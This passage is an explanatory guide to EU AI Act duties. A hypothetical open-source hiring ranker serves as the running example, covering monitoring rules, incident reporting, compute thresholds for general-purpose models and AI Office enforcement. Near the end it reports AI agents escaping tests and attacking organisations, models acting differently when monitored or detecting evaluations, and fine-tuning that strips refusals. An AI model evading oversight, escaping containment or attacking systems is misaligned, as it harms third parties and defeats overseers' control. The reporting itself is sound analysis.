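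These figures are now four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%, and information on interpretability, which users need to understand the model's output, in only about 20%. Its sample and method differed from the earlier study's, so the higher share of cards with evaluation results does not show how much documentation has improved.

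Writing a better model card doesn't have to take long. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. An Annex IV file would take far longer, but a maintainer could cover the purpose and known limits in an afternoon.

### Late and outdated documents

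A provider has to write the technical documentation before release. If it waits until an authority asks, it will probably have forgotten why it made some choices. This is a particular problem for the maintainers, who trained their first version years before they sold any support. They may be able to reconstruct decisions from old, dated code changes and discussions. But if they no longer know where the hiring records came from, they should say so in the documentation and consider retraining on data they can trace.

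A language model could draft much of the file from the code and test results, but it would have to guess at reasons that nobody wrote down. Leaving those reasons blank is better than including a plausible guess, because an authority might rely on the guess.

Logs are even harder to replace. If the ranker did not record whether recruiters opened the CVs in March, nobody can reliably find out in September. Michael Cooper, founder of AGLedger, also argues that records rebuilt afterwards would not comply with Article 12, which requires automatic recording (Data Governance Signal, *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*). His reading fits the text of the article.

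Documents also go out of date when the software changes and nobody updates them. Suppose version 3.3 starts using applicants' postcodes, but the documentation still describes version 3.2. An employer who read it would not know to check whether the new version disadvantages people from poorer areas. The maintainers can reduce this risk by keeping the documentation in the same repository as the code and having the release script stop if the version numbers differ. The script only compares version numbers, so someone still has to read the text to check that it is correct.

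Automation works best for facts that a tool already records. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental impact sections came from model-building tools that generate part of the card automatically. The maintainers could generate version numbers, training settings and test results the same way, and spend their time on the explanations.

They also need to keep old versions of the file. If they release the paid version in December 2027, they must keep its documents available until December 2037. Under Article 18(2), each Member State decides how documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or stops its activity. The maintainers should keep a copy outside the hosting platform and agree on who would look after it if one of them left.

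### Does paperwork displace safety work?

One criticism of documentation duties is that they take time away from making systems safer. If the two maintainers spend a week on the file, they cannot spend that week testing the ranker on applicants with disabilities. A large company can hire people to write the file, but in a small project the same people write it and test the system. An authority can also inspect a file more easily than a system's behaviour, which gives providers a reason to improve the file first.

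The industry paper *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (EAIF, 2025) raises a narrower concern about duplicate documentation in sectors that already have their own rules, such as medical devices and aviation. The Act partly addresses this by allowing a single set of technical documentation for many regulated products. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules together. Neither measure helps the maintainers, because their ranker is not a regulated product.

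The best reply to the broader criticism is that much of the file records safety work the provider has to do anyway. The maintainers cannot fill in item 3 without measuring accuracy for different groups, or item 5 without managing risks. Writing the file can also expose missing work. If the maintainers have to write that nobody has tested the effects of disability, they may run that test before release.

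This reply is convincing only if the provider writes the documentation early enough to act on what it finds. A file finished after release cannot improve the version in use, and some entries, such as the description of the hardware, will rarely make a hiring tool safer. If time is limited, the maintainers should start with the entries that could change their decision to release: the purpose, the known limits, the test results and the remaining risks.

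## Monitoring after release and reporting incidents

The last item in the Annex IV file is a plan for monitoring the system after release. Testing before release cannot replace this plan, because the applicants, the employers and the software all change. A ranker that treated women and men alike in December may stop doing so in March, after a software update or a change in who applies.

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Article 72 requires the two maintainers, as the provider, to collect and analyse data on how the ranker performs, and Article 26 requires the 40-person firm, as the deployer, to monitor its own use of the ranker. Article 73 sets out who must report a serious incident to the authorities, and by when.

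### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or elsewhere, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as the chatbots applicants use to write their CVs. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so the maintainers' plan could fit on one page.

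| Question | The maintainers' answer |
|---|---|
| What do we watch? | Shortlisting rates for women and men, unreadable files, how often recruiters open low-ranked CVs |
| Where do the data come from? | Weekly totals from the firm, public bug reports, and a fixed set of test CVs that we rerun before each update |
| When do we investigate? | When the gap between men and women passes a limit set in advance |
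| Who acts? | The second maintainer, or the first if the second is away |
| What if it is serious? | Withdraw the version, warn users, report to the authority |

The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to replace the template with guidance. Providers still need a plan, but Cooley describes the result as additional flexibility in post-market monitoring for small mid-caps, which are firms somewhat larger than SMEs.

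### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 gives the firm these main duties:

- use the ranker according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the ranker, pass relevant information to the provider and keep the logs;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

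If the firm has reason to think that using the ranker as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This applies even if nobody has been harmed yet. However, the risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so the firm does not have to stop every time the ranker makes a mistake that the instructions already disclose.

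### A monitoring rule and its false alarms

Suppose the firm is staffing a new branch in early 2028. For 12 weeks, 50 women and 50 men apply each week for the same kind of sales job, and the ranker normally shortlists 30% of each group. That makes about 15 women and 15 men a week, but chance moves both numbers around. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6 people

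A week with five more men than women on the shortlist is therefore not unusual. The maintainers need a limit that is rarely reached by chance but is soon reached when there is a real fault. The table compares three possible rules, using approximate figures.

| Investigate when the shortlist has | Chance of a false alarm in 12 weeks | Chance of an alarm within four weeks if the women's rate halves |
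|---|---|---|
| 10 more men than women in any one week | 21% | 78% |
| 10 more men than women in two weeks running | 0.4% | 23% |
| 25 more men than women over the last four weeks | Under 4% | 75% |

The four-week total is the best choice here. It catches a halving of the women's rate almost as often as the one-week rule, with far fewer false alarms. One false alarm takes the maintainers an afternoon to investigate, but if alarms are frequent, people stop looking into them.

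The firm's invented figures for the first six weeks look like this:

| Week | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap over the last four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16 | |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 7 | 26 |

The total passes the limit in week 6, although no single week had a gap of 10. The cause could be an update, or a new job advertisement that attracted different applicants. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the maintainers have to investigate.

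A firm that receives 300 applications a year would need 16 months to get applications from the 200 women and 200 men the rule requires. A firm that small should rely more on the fixed test CVs, which can reveal a faulty update before anyone installs it but cannot detect a change in who applies. The false-alarm figures also cover only one comparison in one direction, so false alarms become more common if the maintainers watch several groups.

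### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

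Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents* also includes events that "may cause" such harm, but under the Act's definition the harm or infringement must have already happened. Harm to health or property has to be serious, whereas any infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights seems to count, which could include a single discriminatory rejection.

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
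|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, one that harms people in several Member States) | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Ordinarily, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

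The Act called for guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published one. The Commission's announcement gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed that date for hiring tools.

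Another law firm, A&O Shearman, gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a fundamental-rights incident that financial firms would have to report. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects women is a close parallel. The draft does not cover the largest general-purpose models, whose providers have separate incident duties.

### Who must tell whom after week 6

In the example, the firm installed version 3.3 of the ranker at the start of week 4. The update accidentally made career gaps affect the score again, and testing did not catch this because few of the test CVs contained a gap.

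| Day | What happens | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, week 6) | The gap passes the limit. The recruiter stops using the ranking and saves the logs. | The firm tells the maintainers. |
| 3 (Monday, week 7) | The firm reruns the applications from weeks 4 to 6 on both versions. Version 3.2 shortlists women and men equally, and version 3.3 does not. | The firm sends the totals to the maintainers and informs the authority that it has suspended use. The maintainers withdraw version 3.3, warn other users and inform the authority of the risk. |
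| 4 (Tuesday, week 7) | The firm finds that it has already rejected women because of their rank, without reading their CVs. | The firm tells the maintainers immediately, then the authority. The maintainers send an initial incident report. |
| 15 (Saturday, week 8) | Latest date for the report, counting from the first alarm. | The maintainers add what they have learned since. |

The alarm on day 0 is not a serious incident, because a gap in the figures may have an innocent explanation. By day 3, the firm and the maintainers have good reason to believe that version 3.3 poses a risk to equal treatment. Article 26 therefore requires the firm to suspend use, and Article 20 requires the maintainers to correct the fault. If the recruiter had read every CV and the ranking had not led to any rejections, there would probably be no serious incident to report.

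The rejections found on day 4, however, put women at a disadvantage, and the firm would struggle to justify penalising career gaps in a sales job. This is probably indirect discrimination under Directive 2006/54/EC and therefore a serious incident. Reporting it is safer than waiting for a court to decide, although a report can look like an admission. A court could take years, and a 15-day deadline would be pointless if firms could wait that long.

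The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If the firm had waited ten days after finding the rejections to tell the maintainers, they might have had only five left to report the incident. Their support contract should require the firm to report problems within a day or two. Counting from the first alarm, as the table does, is stricter than the Act seems to require, but it avoids a dispute over when suspicion became awareness.

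Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The maintainers should therefore stop offering version 3.3 but keep an exact copy of it, along with the code changes and test results.

If employers in several Member States had installed the same update, the two-day limit might apply. The maintainers should look for similar complaints from other countries as soon as they confirm the fault.

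Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the women who lost out. If the ranker had shortlisted women at the same rate as men in weeks 4 to 6, it would have shortlisted 46 women instead of 22. The firm should reconsider the applications of the women who were not shortlisted while the jobs are still open, whatever the authority decides.

### What NIST asks for, and the gaps it found

Most of the NIST framework's advice on this subject is in the category Manage 4. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers feedback from users, appeals, incident response, recovery and retiring the system. Manage 4.3 calls for organisations to tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. A firm that followed the framework would therefore tell the rejected women about the fault. NIST sets no deadline for this, and no authority would notice if the firm never did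 it.

NIST has since examined how well organisations can do this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and sorts monitoring into six categories. The table applies each category to the ranker and gives a difficulty from the report.

| Category | A question about the ranker | A difficulty that the report describes |
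|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are women's and men's shortlisting rates still equal? | Teams lack baselines, thresholds and reliable correct answers |
| Operational | Does every copy still write its log? | Logs are scattered across different systems |
| Human factors | Do recruiters still open low-ranked CVs? | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Are applicants using hidden text to climb the ranking? | Some systems may behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
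| Compliance | Does the firm use the ranker only for office jobs? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Do the same people lose out at many employers? | Incident reports miss harm spread thinly over many people |

The lack of correct answers is a serious problem in hiring because the firm will never learn how the people it rejected would have done in the job. It can monitor shortlisting rates, but not whether the ranker chose the best applicants. Many teams also struggle to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's performance. The maintainers' rule detects one kind of drift, and only because they decided beforehand what to compare.

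Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners and researchers find hard, so their report does not show how often monitoring fails in practice. They focused on generative AI, and some of their concerns, such as deceptive behaviour, hardly apply to a simple ranking system. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The report offers no monitoring rule or threshold, and leaves open how often to monitor and who should do it.

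In November 2026, NIST published a report on incidents, IR 8621. It covers a May workshop with more than 400 participants and deals with both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists these areas for future work:

- updating its cybersecurity guidelines on incident response, SP 800-61;
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
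- monitoring and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

The April 2025 revision of SP 800-61 is guidance on cybersecurity (NIST, 2025). *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides from the workshop, describes a separate workstream on misuse and malfunction. That workstream concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, so a biased hiring tool is unlikely to be a priority. The AI Act is ahead in assigning responsibilities, which Articles 26 and 73 already do for high-risk systems. But a clear division of duties does not help much if the provider and the deployer cannot contact each other, as often happens with open-source software.

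### When maintainers cannot see who runs their software

The maintainers know about the firm because it pays them. They do not know who else has downloaded the ranker, which version those people use or what happens to their applicants. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and the same is true of a downloadable program.

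| Measure | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker with a form for unfair results | Collects problems in one public, dated place | Reaches few rejected applicants, and people may post personal data |
| Private security contact | Lets people report an attack method before it becomes public | Someone has to read the messages |
| Advisories and a mailing list | Warn users about faulty versions | Reach only those who subscribe or check |
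| Version withdrawal | Stops most new installations | Leaves existing copies running |
| Version check at start-up | Warns anyone running a withdrawn version | Users can turn it off, and it needs an internet connection |
| Monitoring script included with the tool | Lets each employer apply the four-week rule itself | The maintainers see the result only if the employer shares it |

The version check is probably the most useful of these because it can warn users the maintainers don't know about. The program downloads a short public list of withdrawn versions and shows a warning if its own version is on it. It does not have to send any information about applicants, but the server hosting the list will normally receive the user's internet address, so the instructions should mention the check.

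Platforms handle withdrawal differently. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, maintainers can "yank" a release, and installers then normally skip it unless a user requests that exact version. This suits version 3.3 quite well, because new users would avoid the fault while investigators could still examine the software. The maintainers should give the reason in the release notes, with a specific warning such as "Ranks applicants with career gaps too low, do not use" rather than "bug fixes".

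The maintainers would learn more from automatic usage reports, but employers may not want hiring software that sends data to strangers. If the maintainers offer such reports, they should make them optional and limit them to totals. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute. A participant in the NIST workshops expected that users would ignore them, or that only unhappy users would answer.

Rejected applicants are the hardest group to reach because they rarely know which tool the employer used. The maintainers could give employers a template notice for applicants that includes the tool's name and a contact address. Article 26 already requires employers to tell applicants about the system, so adding these two lines would take little effort.

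Security faults may bring further duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). If the maintainers count as manufacturers under that law because they sell support, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in the ranker. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for developers and businesses of all sizes.

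### How far these measures satisfy each framework

For a volunteer project that follows the NIST framework, these measures cover much of Manage 4. They let the maintainers collect feedback, tell users about errors and respond to problems. They help less with appeals, because only the employer can reverse a rejection, and with retiring the system, because old copies keep running. The maintainers can record both as risks they cannot control.

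Article 72 is harder to satisfy because it requires active and systematic data collection, and an issue tracker only records the complaints people choose to submit. The maintainers would have a reasonable case if they combined the tracker with the firm's weekly totals and regular reruns of the test CVs, since the duty is proportionate and they cannot demand data from employers they have no contact with. A provider with no data from any deployer would have a much weaker case. It could offer a few employers free help in return for their totals, which would give it at least some evidence from real use.

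If the maintainers had never sold support and were not the provider, Article 72 would not apply to them. The firm would still have to monitor the ranker and stop using it if it became too risky. When a deployer cannot reach the provider about a serious incident, Article 26 applies the reporting rules of Article 73 to the deployer. The Act does not specifically cover a system that has no provider, but the firm should assume that it must report the incident itself. An employer should therefore check that the maintainers respond to messages before relying on free software to choose staff.

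## Publishing or fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The AI Act's requirements for risk management, testing and monitoring depend on a system's purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models that apply regardless of how people later use them. These rules took effect in August 2025, so a team that publishes such a model today cannot wait until December 2027 to comply.

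The two maintainers' model only ranks job applicants, so it is not general-purpose. The rules could still concern them if they adapted an existing language model to summarise CVs. The rules matter more for a university group that trains its own language model and posts the weights online.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act expects a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" but gives no way to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a rough test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The total number of operations used in training is the model's training compute.

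Developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose the university group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

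6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

The result is just under the threshold, but the model could still be general-purpose, because the Commission calls its test indicative. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. The test can also err the other way, since a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴. Recital 98 also suggests that the group's model, which has seven billion parameters, is general-purpose. Under that recital, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision.

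Later training could also take the group over the threshold, since another 400 billion tokens would bring its total compute to about 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so the group would probably have to count the compute from both rounds of training. A group this close to the threshold should keep a running total and write down why it thinks its model is outside the rules.

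The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²². It raised this to 10²³ after noticing that several of its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. By July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that may exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

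The Commission does not appear to have revised the threshold in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days after the Digital Omnibus entered into force, gives the same figure. The law firm dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has left open using benchmarks later.

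### What the provider of a model has to do

Offering a model for download or online access can be enough to place it on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when several organisations train a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator. A university should therefore check what obligations it would have as provider before agreeing to lead such a project.

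Articles 53 and 54 contain these duties:

| Duty | What it involves | Does it apply to a qualifying open-source model? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A file on the model's design, training, testing, data, compute and energy use, which the AI Office can request | No |
| Information for those who build on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the type and origin of the data | No |
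| Copyright policy | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rights reservations | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | A sufficiently detailed account of what the provider trained the model on | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Only for providers outside the EU, before release | No |

The information in the second row matters to anyone who builds a high-risk system on another company's model. If the maintainers used a closed model to summarise CVs, they could not inspect it, so they would need the provider's account of its limits for their own Annex IV file.

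A rights reservation is a statement by a copyright holder that others may not mine a work for data. The university group would need a way to detect such statements before collecting web pages, because removing the pages from a trained model is very difficult. The law in this area is still developing. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* discusses the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026, but the judges do not have to follow it.

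The Commission has issued a template for the public summary. Providers use it to list their main data collections and give an overview of the rest, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). A group that records its sources as it collects them can fill in the template fairly quickly, but a group that downloaded a large mixed dataset years ago may have to reconstruct where the data came from.

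### What an open-source release escapes

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the requirements to prepare documentation, provide information to those who build on the model, and appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This difference is reasonable because anyone can examine published weights, but the weights do not show which books or websites the developer used.

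To qualify, the provider must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so it does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids sharing modified copies, or requires some users to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, although many people described the model as open source.

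Under Recital 102, a licence can still count as free and open-source if it requires users to credit the original provider and to keep the same or comparable terms when they distribute the model. Licences that ban particular harmful uses are harder to judge because they restrict use, though a regulator might accept the safety reasons for doing so. A small group can avoid the question by choosing a standard licence such as Apache 2.0.

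The provider also must not monetise the model. A group that sells support for its model could lose the exemption and have to write all the documentation it skipped, so keeping basic notes on training from the start would be sensible.

The exemption also disadvantages people who build on the model. If the maintainers built their CV summaries on an open-source model, its provider would not owe them the information in the second row of the table, and they might have only a model card with little detail to work from. They could still ask for a written agreement under Article 25(4), but a research group that has never heard of them may not answer.

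### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Small projects adapt existing language models far more often than they train new ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

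Suppose the maintainers fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, or roughly a million CVs. The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens.

| Training | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |

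The maintainers would have to use 5,000 times as much compute to reach the limit of one third of the original compute. On one processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, their fine-tuning would take about 33 hours, and reaching the limit would take 19 years.

Developers often do not publish their training compute. Freshfields explains that if the modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes one third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower limit is about 700 times the compute the maintainers used.

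A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the changes and the new training data. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to pass the limit.

The one-third rule applies only to duties for models. If the maintainers put their fine-tuned model into the ranker and sold support for it, they would be the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute the fine-tuning took. They would have to test the summaries for invented qualifications and bias.

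### The largest models and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is 100 times the lower threshold. Systemic risks are those that the most advanced models could pose to the EU as a whole, for example to public health or security. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. All these rules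 apply to open-source models too. A small project is unlikely to be affected, since the processor in the fine-tuning example would need almost 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and one of its commitments is to divide responsibility clearly inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor the work, and give assurance that it is effective. The Govern function of the NIST framework addresses similar responsibilities in less detail.

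The Code's first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that refuses must still show by other means that it complies with the law, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. For a small open-source provider, the copyright chapter is probably the most useful part of the Code, because the copyright duty remains even when the open-source exemption applies.

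### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

Training compute measures how much calculation went into a model, not what the model can do or how much harm it could cause. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

Distillation illustrates the problem. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model gains abilities that would take far more compute to learn from ordinary text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples generated with its large reasoning model, R1, and they became much better at mathematics. The fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training.

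The lifecycle rule that Orrick describes may partly deal with this. If it extends to distilled copies, a company cannot avoid the Act's duties by training a huge model and releasing only a small copy. It is even less clear what compute an outsider must count when it distils another company's model, especially if that company keeps its training compute secret. A small team doing this should not rely only on its own low compute figure.

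Heavy post-training is harder to deal with. After a model has learned from text, developers can improve it by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. This can make it much better at programming, for example, with a far smaller proportional increase in total compute. The formula also fits this stage poorly, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts.

The one-third rule has the same weakness. Someone could fine-tune a model to answer dangerous questions that its developer had trained it to refuse, with less compute than the maintainers used on CVs. Most people would call that a significant change in risk. The legal test arguably covers it, because the test refers to risk as well as compute. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third, which suggests that it would not treat this person as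 a provider.

The main argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and its dataset. Capability tests require a finished model and cost money, their results can be disputed, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The Commission also needed a criterion that small developers could check themselves, and a university group can do one line of arithmetic much more easily than it can prove that its model lacks "significant generality".

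The thresholds are also only presumptions, since the Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ and exempt a harmless one above it. It must also adjust that threshold when technology requires it. These powers answer much of the criticism in principle, but they depend on somebody noticing which models are dangerous. A capable model from a little-known developer could spread widely before the Commission examined it, and if the weights were public, nobody could recall every copy.

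Compute therefore seems useful for showing most small projects that they have no obligations, but not for deciding which models are safe. A team whose model falls below every threshold should still test it for the harms it could plausibly cause. The NIST Generative AI Profile is useful for this because it has no compute threshold.

Even a good measure would need checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to develop ways to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. The signatories, who include several organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

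### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce the model's risks, acting through the AI Office. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

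Detailed procedures followed on 10 August in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond before it receives a fine.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside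 evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal requests. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not responding.

The most serious cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents. In November it asked for more detail, including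 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

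The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research and development before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The Commission's best answer is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is strong if the model was already on the market when it escaped, but weaker if the company had never released it, even though the harm to the victims would be the same.

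Staffing may limit how many such cases the Office can handle. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

With so few people, the Office is unlikely to begin by evaluating a university's 7-billion-parameter model. But it can see that a training summary is missing without evaluating the model, and it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. If training the group's model takes more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the group should publish the summary along with the weights.

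## Showing that the requirements are met

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before release. Before the two maintainers of the applicant ranker release the paid version in December 2027, they have to assess it themselves, sign a declaration that it complies, add the CE marking and register it in an EU database.

### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, makes the procedure depend on the kind of system.

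| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including hiring | The provider |
| Regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

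If the relevant standards and specifications are still missing in December 2027, a company that sells face recognition will need a notified body to assess its system. The maintainers can assess their ranker themselves either way.

The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product uses a high-risk AI system as a safety component. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

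In a self-assessment under Annex VI, the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.

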